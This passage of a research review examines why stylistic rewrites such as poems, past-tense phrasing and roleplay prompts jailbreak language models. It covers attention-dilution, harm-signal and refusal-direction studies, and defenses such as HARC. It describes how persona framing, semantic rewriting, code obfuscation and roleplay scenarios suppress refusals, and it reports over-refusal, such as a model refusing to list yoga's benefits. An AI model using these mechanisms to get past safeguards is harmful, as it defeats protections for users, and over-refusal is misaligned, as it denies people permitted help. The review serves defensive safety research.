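
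Kim and Kim (*Refuse without Refusal*, 2026) found that better training examples can ease this trade-off. They split the refusals in safety data into a stock statement of refusal and an explanation of the reasons. Training on the stock statements made models rely on superficial cues, such as a dangerous-sounding word in a harmless question. Training on the explanations alone reduced over-refusal while keeping safety comparable. At least some of the apparent conflict therefore came from models poorly distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

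Safety training still often increases refusals of harmless requests, a problem Kim and Kumar (2026) take up in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. Reasoning before answering helps, but they warn that the reasoning can simply justify a reply the model was going to give anyway. They therefore let the model explore unsafe lines of thought in its reasoning while rewarding it for a safe final response. They report that this makes the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and at withstanding attacks that make its reasoning harmful. Although the rewards compete during training, the improvement comes largely from a more accurate harm signal.

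## The view that harmful words get too little attention (attention dilution)

A model's harm signal can also be weak because too little information about the harmful words reaches the parts of the model that trigger refusals. On the attention dilution account, a poem causes this by surrounding the harmful words with imagery, scene-setting and unusual phrasing. An attention head's weights add up to 1, so the more weight these other words get, the less is left for the harmful ones.

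### A worked example

Just before the model answers, each head computes a vector $q$ from the last token of the prompt and a vector $k_j$ from each token $j$. The score $s_j$ measures how well the two match:

$$s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax formula then makes each token's weight $a_j$ proportional to $e^{s_j}$. Suppose a prompt has ten harmful tokens and $n$ others, and each harmful token scores $\delta$ higher than each of the others. The harmful tokens together then get the share

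$$A=\frac{10\,e^{\delta}}{10\,e^{\delta}+n}.$$

| Tokens in the prompt | Lead of the harmful tokens ($\delta$) | Attention on the harmful tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 73% |
| 66 | 1 | 33% |
| 66 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 20 | −0.7 | 33% |
| 20 | 5 | 99% |
| 66 | 5 | 96% |

The 66-token prompt is 3.3 times as long as the 20-token one, which matches the average length ratio between the poems and the prose requests that Sorokoletova and colleagues studied. With a lead of 1, the extra length more than halves the attention on the harmful tokens. Restoring it to 73% would require a lead of about 2.7.

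Attention to the harmful tokens can also fall without any change in prompt length. If the ten other tokens in the short prompt are style words that score 1.7 higher than plain words would, the harmful tokens score 0.7 lower than the style words and again get only 33% of the attention. This is diversion towards style words rather than dilution by length. Both can produce identical attention weights, so researchers have to separate them by changing the prompt, for example by adding neutral padding, which increases length without adding style.

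The table also shows that prompt length matters only for heads that modestly favor harmful words. In a head that gives those words a lead of 5, the longer prompt has little effect.

A model can't give a specific harmful answer without using the words that specify the request, so those words must still get enough attention to shape the answer. Attention dilution can therefore explain the missing refusal only if the heads that contribute to refusals attend too little to the harmful words while the heads that contribute to the answer still attend to them enough. An average over all heads could easily miss this difference.

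### Attention slipping

The most direct measurements come from Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*. They studied jailbreaks that leave a harmful request in its original words and add other text around it. For each head, they summed the weights that the last token of the prompt gave to the harmful request, once with the added text and once without. The ratio is the *attention rate*:

$$\text{attention rate}=\frac{\text{attention on the request with the added text}}{\text{attention on the request alone}}.$$

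In one experiment, an automated search repeatedly changed 60 added tokens to make the model more likely to answer. The median attention rate across Gemma-2 9B's heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. The rate also fell in the other three open-weight models tested, and the researchers found the same pattern with two other types of jailbreak.

The number of added tokens stayed at 60, so length cannot explain the fall from 0.8 to 0.3. Length probably explains much of the initial drop from 1 to 0.8, before the search had much effect. Most of the lost attention was therefore due to diversion. But the attention rate is the same for a head that falls from 1% to 0.3% as for one that falls from 90% to 27%, and the first head may never have affected refusals.

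Hu and colleagues also looked at two existing defenses that alter some of the words in a prompt. The stronger the defense, the higher the attention rate and the lower the attack success rate (ASR). Dilution predicts this, but altering words changes much besides attention.

Their own defense divides the attention scores by a number $T$ below 1 before the softmax, which widens every lead. In the example above, $T=0.37$ would turn a lead of 1 into one of 2.7 and restore the 73%. The defense lowered the ASR, but Hu and colleagues point out that it could do so in two ways. If the harmful request has the lead, it gets more attention and the model may refuse. If the added text has the lead, the request gets even less attention, and the model may miss what the user wanted and write something harmless. Only a refusal supports the dilution account, so refusals need to be counted separately.

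None of these jailbreaks was a stylistic rewrite. A poem usually rewords the request, so researchers can't compare the attention the same words receive before and after the rewrite.

### Attention to style across models

Xiao and colleagues measured attention to style in 35 of the 36 models they tested with and without style phrases. For each request, they took the average attention per token on the style phrase and subtracted the average on the harmful subject. Models with a larger difference tended to have more ASR inflation, with a rank correlation of 0.456 (p = 0.006). A rank correlation compares two orderings and is 1 if they match exactly. Because all the models got the same requests, this is evidence about whether style phrases divert attention from the harmful subject, not about the effect of prompt length.

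The correlation is moderate, and the p-value again treats models from the same family as independent. Mistral's models had the most inflation and generally the largest attention difference, while Gemma's had the smallest difference and little or no inflation. If the correlation mostly reflects differences between the six families, there are effectively only six data points. With six points, a rank correlation would have to reach 0.89 to be significant. The families also differ in their safety training, which could affect both attention and refusals.

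The correlation was not significant on two of the seven benchmarks, and Xiao and colleagues have a reasonable explanation for each. Models refused nearly all of the blunt requests in XSTest, so there was little inflation to explain, and the attention difference hardly varied between models on MedSafetyBench. The attention measure also averages over every head and layer, so it can't show whether the heads that matter for refusals were the ones attending to style.

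### Attention to verse within one model

Sorokoletova and colleagues compared prompts within a single model, so differences between model families could not affect the comparison. They recorded Qwen3-14B's attention to each prompt while it generated the first 50 tokens of its answer. They sorted the prompt's tokens into six groups, including harmful content, figurative language and punctuation, and divided the answer into three phases and the model's 40 layers into four blocks. Averaging the attention within each combination gave $6\times3\times4=72$ numbers per prompt.

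They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict something from a model's internal measurements. One probe told verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Two others predicted whether the answer would be unsafe, with only 67% accuracy for prose and 66% for verse. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time for prose, where the researchers balanced the two classes, and always guessing "safe" would have been right 53% of the time for verse. More flexible classifiers did no better.

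If poems succeeded mainly because the harmful words got too little attention, those words should get clearly less attention in successful poems than in failed ones. The 72 numbers include the attention on those words in every phase and block, yet they predict the outcome poorly. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that safety-relevant computation probably happens largely outside attention, for example in the MLPs.

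That conclusion may be too strong, because the 72 numbers leave out a lot. For each token, the researchers kept only the highest weight that any of the 40 heads gave it. A refusal-related head could stop attending to a harmful word without changing that maximum, as long as another head still attended to the word. Their last block also combines 33 of the 40 layers, including all the middle ones, where other studies have found many of the heads involved in refusals.

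Another problem is that the measurements cover attention during the answer, when the model has already begun to refuse or comply. A model that is writing harmful instructions presumably has to keep attending to the request, so the answer could be affecting the attention instead of the other way round. Attention at the last token of the prompt, which Hu and colleagues used, would be a better test of dilution.

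### Whether attention weights explain anything

All these studies assume that a word with more attention weight has more influence on the output. Researchers have argued about this since Jain and Wallace tested it on recurrent networks, an older type of language model, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They found that attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. They could also find very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. For example, the network still rated one movie review as negative when the weights emphasized "was" instead of "waste", the word emphasized by the original weights.

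Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the argument from alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network, so weights inserted by hand reveal little about how it works. They also argued that attention can be *an* explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

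The reply, "Attention is not not Explanation", first tested whether the networks needed attention at all by giving every word the same weight. On one news dataset the score barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention could hardly explain the predictions there. In a second test, whole networks were trained to use unusual weights, which were then given to a simpler model. On movie reviews, the simpler model scored 0.905 with normally trained weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the unusual ones. The normal weights therefore carried information about which words mattered.

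In a third study, *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the attention weights in trained text classifiers. Their findings fell between those of the first two studies, with attention predicting a word's importance, but noisily.

Each layer of a transformer moves information between tokens, so by the middle of the model the vector at a comma may already carry information about the harmful word before it. A later head that attends to the comma can pick up that information while giving the harmful word no weight. A drop in attention to the word would then not matter. A head can also attend to a word but pass on little that affects the answer.

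*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a case where attention did not explain whether a language model obeyed an instruction not to use a particular word. The average attention on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed, and the attention on "do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over heads, so a few important heads could still have differed.

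The dispute doesn't rule out dilution, but it means that even a strong correlation between attention and refusals can't establish it. Researchers have to change the attention and see whether the refusals change.

### Adding padding and restoring attention

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) did both, though with safety classifiers instead of chatbots. The researchers hid short harmful texts in harmless Wikipedia passages and increased the total length from about 250 words to about 32,000. The average share of harmful texts that the classifiers caught fell from 76% to 25%. When the researchers filled the same space with copies of the harmful text, the share fell only from 85% to 67.5%. Length alone therefore reduced detection somewhat, but the shrinking proportion of harmful text reduced it much more.

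The attention weights changed as the account predicts. In the six classifiers whose internals the researchers examined, attention on the harmful text fell by a factor of three to five, but it didn't fall when the filler was copies of that text.

Chen and colleagues then limited the classifiers to the harmful text, and the share caught rose from 48% to 70%. As a control, they kept an equal amount of the filler instead, and the share dropped to 24%. Next they left the filler in place and multiplied the attention on the harmful text in the 5% of heads that picked it out most consistently. Multiplying by 2, 4 and 8 raised the share caught by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 percentage points. Doing the same in randomly chosen heads slightly lowered it.

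The steady increase is good evidence that lost attention causes some of the failures. But even an eightfold boost recovered less than a third of what removing the filler did. The rest may depend on attention in other heads, or on effects of the filler unrelated to attention on the harmful text.

Dilution of this kind seems unlikely to explain the effect of verse. When the total length rose from about 250 to about 1,000 words, the share of harmful texts that the classifiers caught fell by about 12 points on average. This padding added hundreds of words on unrelated subjects. Verse adds far fewer words, both in total and relative to the original length, and most of them concern the request. Yet verse raised Qwen3-14B's ASR by 36 points. The comparison is rough because classifiers and chatbots may respond differently to padding.

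### A few heads with a large effect

Dilution would be more dangerous if refusals depended on only a few attention heads, because a poem would then only have to draw those few away from the harmful words. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found this dependence in four open-weight models. They scored each head by how much of its output lay along the refusal direction. When they switched off a small fraction of the heads, starting with the highest-scoring, harmful answers increased substantially. In Llama-2, the top eight heads also had a much lower combined score on jailbreak prompts than on the original requests.

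The researchers then trained models with randomly chosen heads switched off at each step, so that no small group could become indispensable. These models resisted jailbreaks considerably better. This suggests that relying on a few heads is a weakness, but it doesn't suggest that jailbreaks exploit that weakness by diverting attention.

A head's output depends on more than its weights. If $v_j$ is the vector that the head passes on from token $j$, its contribution along the refusal direction $r$ is

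$$\sum_j a_j\,(r\cdot v_j).$$

Dilution lowers the sum by reducing the weights $a_j$ on the harmful tokens. But the sum can also fall because the harmful tokens themselves contribute less, as they would if the model failed to recognize a metaphor as harmful, or because other tokens contribute negative amounts, which make refusal less likely. If each harmful token contributes 1 and the rest contribute 0, the longer prompt in the worked example lowers the sum from 0.73 to 0.33. If the other tokens contribute −0.5 instead, the sum falls from 0.60 to about zero.

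Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found signs of such a push in two Llama models. Some heads in the early layers contributed to refusal on plain harmful requests but much less when a jailbreak succeeded. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to individual tokens and found that the text added by the jailbreak made negative contributions. Other heads, in the middle layers, stayed strongly active even when the model complied. A general loss of attention to the harmful words would not produce this pattern. However, only 2 to 3% of roughly 10,000 attempted jailbreaks met the criteria for inclusion, and the pattern may not hold for stylistic rewrites.

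### Rescaling the heads linked to tense

Park and colleagues did intervene on heads, in a study of one stylistic rewrite, putting requests in the past tense. Switching off the heads they had linked to this rewrite lowered the ASR only moderately, so they instead multiplied each part of those heads' outputs by a number, and trained the numbers to make the model refuse past-tense requests. In the full method, ASGuard, they then fine-tuned the model on refusals with this rescaling in place, and removed it afterwards. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, with over-refusal measured on harmless requests chosen to look harmful.

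| Change to the model | Past-tense ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 28.9% |
| Linked heads switched off | 29% | 34.7% |
| Linked heads rescaled | 13% | 66.2% |
| Random heads rescaled | 25% | 43.3% |
| Full method, linked heads | 8% | 66.8% |
| Full method, random heads | 5% | 89.0% |

Rescaling the linked heads lowered the ASR much more than rescaling random ones, but it also made the model refuse two thirds of the harmless requests. For each point it cut from the ASR, it added about 1.3 points of over-refusal, compared with 0.85 for the random heads. So some of the benefit came from training the model to refuse more in general, which works with almost any heads. The choice of heads mattered more in the full method, where random heads gave a slightly lower ASR than the linked heads but far more over-refusal. The training and test requests also appear to be past-tense versions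 of the same 100 requests, which would make the method look more effective than it is on new ones.

These results provide little evidence for or against dilution, because the researchers changed the heads' outputs and not their attention weights. The same is true of the experiments in which Deng and colleagues amplified continuation heads. Park and colleagues themselves think the model detects the harm in a past-tense request, and that information about tense then prevents the refusal from starting.

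The past tense is a serious problem for the idea that length causes the effect, because it adds so little text. If it adds four tokens to the 20-token prompt in the example, attention on the harmful tokens falls only from 73% to 66%. Length also doesn't explain why the single style words that Zhang and colleagues added lowered refusals much more than neutral words of the same length did. Diversion could still explain both results, but a single added word would have to take 55% of a head's attention to bring the harmful tokens down to 33%.

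### What would count against the account

Padding plain requests to the length of the poems would decisively test whether length explains the poems' success, but neither poetry study reports this control. If models refuse the padded requests about as often as the short ones, length is not why the poems succeed.

Diversion is harder to rule out because it can occur in a few heads that no one has measured. Researchers would first have to find the heads through which harmful words affect refusals in plain prose. They could then raise the attention weights on the harmful words in the poems to the level found in prose. If the model still answered, lost attention in those heads could not be the main cause. They could also lower those weights in plain requests to the level found in verse. If the model still refused, that would also count against diversion. Both tests need random heads as a control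 and a separate count of refusals.

Many poems never name the harm, so they may contain no harmful words whose weight could be restored. When Sorokoletova and colleagues put explicit terms back into their poems, the safety labels changed even though the rest of the verse still competed for attention. Dilution can explain this only if explicit terms get much higher attention scores than the milder words they replaced. That is plausible, but it would make the poem's vocabulary the main cause and the extra text a minor one.

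Even if restoring attention to the harmful words brought back the refusals, that would not explain why the attention was low. An attention head computes its scores with parameters learned in training. If refusal training contained almost no verse, the head may never have learned to give harmful words a high score in verse. Attention dilution would then be how distribution shift weakens refusals, rather than a rival explanation.

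## Whether the model still recognizes the harm

Distribution shift and attention dilution predict that a harmful poem produces a weaker harm signal in the model than the same request in prose. Mismatched generalization predicts this too, if the ability to spot harm fails to carry over to poetry. Competing objectives predicts a strong harm signal but an even stronger tendency to answer. The attack success rate (ASR) can be the same in either case, so researchers have to measure the signal inside the model.

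They might also find that the harm signal and the pull toward answering are both unchanged, but that the signal no longer triggers a refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded requests, points out that refusal rates can't distinguish lost recognition from recognition that goes unused, although the two need different remedies. Lost recognition calls for more or better safety data, while unused recognition calls for fixing how the model acts on what it recognizes.

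### Separating harm from refusal

The usual way to look for the signal is a difference of means. If $h^{(\ell,i)}(x)$ is the model's internal state at layer $\ell$ and token position $i$ for request $x$, the direction is

$$r^{(\ell,i)}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmful}}}h^{(\ell,i)}(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmless}}}h^{(\ell,i)}(x).$$

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed the refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They read the model's internal states at the template tokens, the fixed formatting between the user's message and the reply. This gave them one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token position. They picked the candidate that worked best on new requests, meaning that removing it stopped refusals, adding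 it caused them, and the model otherwise changed little.

They found such a direction in all 13 open-weight models they tested, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

A single direction captures refusal only approximately. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), a replication, found that removing one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found a distinct direction for each of the eleven kinds of refusal it studied, though refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals for lack of ability.

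It is also unclear whether such a direction represents harm, refusal or a mixture of the two, because a well-trained model refuses nearly all the harmful requests and answers nearly all the harmless ones. To separate them, researchers need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds and read the model's state at two positions. The harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to other harmful requests at the last token of the request, but closer to the harmless requests it answered at the last template token. The first position therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the second seems to reflect what the model is about to do. They computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second.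 In Llama 2, the cosine between these directions was only about 0.1, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to tell them apart. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

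The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment, because "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal. The second result is weaker evidence, because "No" is also a common way to refuse, and the refusal direction could produce that word regardless of the model's judgment. When a reader on the forum LessWrong raised a related point, Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by producing the words of a refusal.

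### What happens to the two signals in a jailbreak

Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally suppressed the refusal signal, while the harm signal stayed strong for some types of jailbreak. A detector they built from the harm signal correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Persuasion prompts reword the request and add reasons to comply, so they are closer to a stylistic rewrite than most jailbreaks are. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in attacks spread over several messages, where harmful and harmless inputs stayed easier to separate along harmfulness directions than along refusal-related ones.

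In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three types of jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They computed both directions from 300 harmful requests and 300 ordinary chat messages, then measured them on jailbreak prompts that had succeeded. They computed a second pair from the first 32 tokens of the models' answers. The table summarizes the results for Llama, and Qwen's were similar.

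| Type of jailbreak | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harm signal in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Strong | Suppressed | Strong |
| Semantic rewriting | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| Code obfuscation | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The first row fits competing objectives or a broken link. The second row is more relevant to verse because semantic rewriting changes the wording of the request itself. That row seems to favor the explanations in which the model fails to recognize the harm.

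The second row is strange, however, because the model answered even though the refusal signal was active. If the refusal direction controlled refusals, the model should have refused. Chua and colleagues took these measurements at a late layer where the two directions had little in common, and this may not be the layer where the refusal direction has the most control over the answer. A language model also did the rewriting, revising each request until it worked. Some of the final versions may have asked for something milder than the original, in which case a weaker harm signal would be accurate.

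Chua and colleagues computed the harm direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones. Any harmful text should therefore register on it, which makes the return of the harm signal during the answer less surprising. But the result shows that a model can fail to register a request as harmful and still understand it well enough to write a harmful answer.

### Why harmless rewrites are needed

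A fall in the harm signal can also be a measurement artifact. Suppose harmful prose scores 2 on a model's harmfulness direction and harmless prose scores −2. The invented figures below show two ways harmful poems could score −2.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Verse, if recognition is lost | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Verse, if every score shifts | −2 | −6 | 4 |

In the last row, the model separates harmful from harmless poems as well as it does prose requests, but verse lowers every score by 4. A researcher who measured only the harmful poems could not tell this drop from a failure to recognize the harm. Chua and colleagues compared their jailbreaks with plain harmless requests, so part of the difference they measured may come from the framing rather than the harm.

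A uniform shift could still cause harmful answers if it pushes the scores of harmful poems below zero and later layers trigger a refusal only above zero. The model would then answer those poems even though the information needed to refuse them is present. Whether to call this lost recognition or a broken link is partly a matter of definition. The remedy would differ, though, because the model would need only a different threshold for verse and would not have to learn to recognize harm in it.

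### Training the two signals to rise together

Chua and colleagues used their findings to design a training method, also called HARC. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosines between the model's state and the two directions, each at its own position in the prompt. For harmful requests, training lowers

$$\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}}),$$

which is zero only when both cosines reach a set margin $m$. For harmless requests, it lowers $\max(0,p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,p_{\text{ref}})$, which is zero when neither cosine is positive. Similar terms apply to the first tokens of the answer. The full method also trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests and penalizes changes in its answers to harmless ones.

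The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests. ASR is averaged over four types of jailbreak, and over-refusal is measured on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Further training | Llama ASR | Llama over-refusal | Qwen ASR | Qwen over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
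| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

HARC lowered ASR further than ordinary fine-tuning did, without making the models refuse more harmless requests. This is an impressive result for a defense but weaker evidence about causes, because ordinary fine-tuning lacked the penalty for changing harmless answers, which could by itself explain much of the difference in over-refusal. Against semantic rewriting, the two methods did about equally well. HARC left an ASR of 6.0% in Llama and 14.0% in Qwen, compared with 4.7% and 15.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. More refusal examples were enough there, without treating the two signals specially.

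Code obfuscation had left little of either signal in the prompt, and HARC reduced its attack success rate only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that their method amplifies a harm signal the model already has but cannot create one. If verse also removed most of the harm signal, this kind of training would probably do little against harmful poems.

### The safety-relay study

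In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful request from two benchmarks, matching its topic, grammatical form and output format. HARC had no such matched requests. They put both versions into four roleplay prompts, which surrounded the unchanged request with a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. Across four open-weight models, average refusal rates were between 41% and 99% for the plain harmful requests and at most 10% for the same requests in roleplay.

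To measure what happened inside the models, the researchers subtracted the average state for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. They called the result $r$ for plain requests and $\delta$ for requests in a roleplay prompt. The share of the plain contrast that survives the roleplay is

$$\rho=\frac{\delta\cdot r}{r\cdot r},$$

which is 1 if the contrast is as strong as before along the same direction, and 0 if none of it is left. At the tokens of the request, they call this share *harmfulness retention*. At the tokens that introduce the model's reply, they call it *refusal transfer*.

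When roleplay turned a refusal into some other response, harmfulness retention in the late layers was 0.75 to 0.80, but refusal transfer was only 0.09 to 0.14. The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones while reading them, but most of that distinction was gone just before they answered. Chowdhury and colleagues call this *safety-relay attenuation* and describe it as a pattern, not an identified mechanism.

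When a model kept refusing despite the roleplay, refusal transfer was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. It had still fallen by at least 70%, so a large drop doesn't always stop a refusal. The comparison also rests on few cases in Llama, which kept refusing 4, 5, 40 and 64 requests under the four roleplay prompts.

For most models, the plain requests came with a short standard system message that the roleplay prompts lacked. This difference probably matters little, because Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, with retention of 0.80 and transfer of 0.11.

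A more serious problem is that the roleplay prompts contained the harmful request word for word. The model's states at those tokens must differ between a harmful request and a harmless one, if only because the words differ. High retention therefore shows that the model still represented the request's content, but not that it still represented it as harmful.

### Which part of the prompt matters, and which edits restore refusal

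Chowdhury and colleagues also tested all eight combinations of the three parts, from the bare request to the full roleplay prompt. Without the persona, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised the share of harmful answers by 38 percentage points on average, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 54. Adding the persona to both raised it by only another 12. The closing instructions tell the model what to produce, so their large effect fits the competing-objectives explanation. A poem may have a narrator and a scene without any such instructions.

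The researchers then edited the models' states at the tokens that introduce the reply. Adding back the contrast that roleplay had removed restored refusals in up to 100% of cases with the best settings. They treat this result as exploratory because they chose those settings and measured the effect on the same requests they had used to compute the edit.

A better test used requests that hadn't been used to compute the edits. In Llama, the researchers copied the outputs of three attention heads from a run without the scenario into a run with it. This lowered the share of harmful answers by 56 percentage points (95% confidence interval 50 to 63). Copying the outputs of random groups of heads didn't have this effect. Most of the 258 requests had appeared in the group's earlier analyses, but that alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

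These three heads clearly carry much of the scenario's influence, but it is less clear what they respond to. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that they distinguish acting out a scenario from analyzing it. However, copying the heads' outputs between two wordings of the instruction to analyze also changed the number of harmful answers.

Shifting the models' states toward the average without the scenario raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. If this edit had repaired the link between harm and refusal, it should not have increased refusals of harmless requests. It seems to have made the models, especially Gemma, more likely to refuse requests in general.

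An edit can also restore refusal fairly easily if it brings back most of a refused prompt's internal state. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) studied 13 cases in which a model refused a prompt but did not refuse a reworded version that questioned the prompt's main claim and then reaffirmed it. Adding back the remaining internal difference between the two prompts restored refusal in 12 cases. This shows that the difference affects refusal, but it could contain almost anything that distinguishes the prompts.

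### Commands, questions and tense

The most direct evidence on style concerns grammar. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests written as commands and 100 harmless ones that sounded similar, and used a language model to rewrite each in seven other grammatical forms, including past-tense questions and the passive voice. In all 16 models tested, at least one other form had a higher attack success rate than the command. The largest increase for each model ranged from 15 to 71 percentage points, with ten attempts per request.

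The researchers then tested whether the models' states still separated harmful from harmless requests. They computed an average state for each group using only the commands, then assigned each new request to the group with the closer average. Accuracy was about 70% for commands and for the other seven forms, even though ASR varied widely. Klerings and colleagues conclude that the models recognize harm equally well in every form but fail to act on it.

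That conclusion is plausible, but 70% accuracy is weak evidence for it, since guessing would give 50%. Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model studied separately, refused all 100 harmful commands and only 25 of the harmless ones. If the larger models distinguish harmful from harmless requests about as well, they must have better information than the classifier found. That information could have faded in the other forms without affecting the 70%. Each test set also had only about 60 requests, too few to rule out a drop of several points.

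To find out what else affects refusals, Klerings and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder* on Gemma-2 2B, which breaks the model's internal state into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature in an early layer responded to commands. When the researchers strengthened it, the model refused all 97 of the harmful requests not phrased as commands that it had previously answered. Strengthening random features by the same amount changed 18% of the answers to refusals.

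The perfect score is partly a result of how the researchers designed the test. They chose features that would increase the refusal signal, and strengthened them enough to push the signal past the level typical of refused requests. Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse between 49% and 66% of the harmless requests it had answered, depending on the form of the request. Weakening the feature produced harmful answers to only 8 of the 100 commands. The command form therefore contributes to refusals in this model, but harmful content usually triggers a refusal without it.

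The same model's results also help interpret the past-tense effect. It gave harmful answers to none of the commands, 11 of the present-tense questions, 12 of the future-tense questions and 17 of the past-tense questions. Most of the increase in this small model came with the change from commands to questions, and the difference between the tenses could be chance. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test present-tense questions, but in Claude 3.5 Sonnet the past tense had a far larger effect than the future tense.

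If a model recognizes harm but refuses only when the request is phrased as a command, distribution shift could explain this without competing objectives. The model could have learned to link harm to refusal only for commands because its refusal training consisted mostly of commands. Finding an intact harm signal would therefore rule out only the version of distribution shift in which the model fails to recognize the harm.

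### Whether the directions can be trusted on rewrites

All these results depend on directions or averages computed mainly from plain requests. Probes trained on a model's internal states often fail on new kinds of text. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect harmful requests. They were over 98% accurate on the kind of data they were trained on, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data, which suggests that they had learned superficial patterns.

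Words are the most likely such pattern. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes clearly detected harm better than a words-only baseline on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. But much of this advantage disappeared on a second set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The probes seem to detect harm partly through meaning and partly through vocabulary.

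A direction that detected only harmful words would produce most of the same findings on jailbreaks. The harm signal stayed strong under persona framing, which keeps the request's words, but fell under semantic rewriting, which replaces them, and code obfuscation, which hides them. The roleplay prompts in the safety-relay study repeated the request exactly, and harmfulness retention was high. Changing the grammar also keeps most of the vocabulary, and the classifier remained accurate. Zhao and colleagues' test with "Certainly" and "No" is evidence that the harmfulness direction affects judgments of harm, but it doesn't show that the direction measures harm correctly in a new style.

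A low score on the harmfulness direction could mean that the model missed the harm, or that it recognized the harm in a way the direction does not capture. This ambiguity matters most for verse, because poems often replace explicit terms with milder ones.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* shows how easily a probe can appear to work on altered text. Its probe for content passed a standard significance test on fourteen encodings, but only two remained after the results were compared with those for text the model could not possibly decode. The paper also withdrew an attempt to use a transferred probe to tell whether the model had stopped recognizing the harm or still recognized it but did not use that recognition. A study of verse could use a control similar to the undecodable text, such as poems with their words scrambled until no request is left.

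The strength of the signal can also depend on where it is measured. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, copied internal states from harmful requests into harmless ones that differed by a single word, to see which states would cause a refusal. Across 40 pairs, the effect was strongest in the middle layers just after the harmful word, and weaker at the end of the prompt. A poem that never names the harm may have no single position to measure, so a weak signal at its last token would be poor evidence that the signal was weak throughout.

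One way around the problem is to compare the same words in two settings. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) measured how the features of a harmful request changed when a jailbreak text surrounded it, and then reversed the changes. This comparison only works if the jailbreak contains the original words, which most poems don't. But the resulting defense also worked on requests that a model had reworded, and worked better than a defense based on a plain difference of means. Surrounding a request with a jailbreak text and rewording it may therefore cause some of the same internal changes.

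Assogba and colleagues also found that the more they reversed these changes, the worse the models became at following instructions in general. This fits the competing-objectives explanation, since it suggests that jailbreaks work partly through the model's tendency to do what the user asks. A strong edit to a model's states can also damage its abilities for other reasons, although knowledge and problem solving suffered much less.

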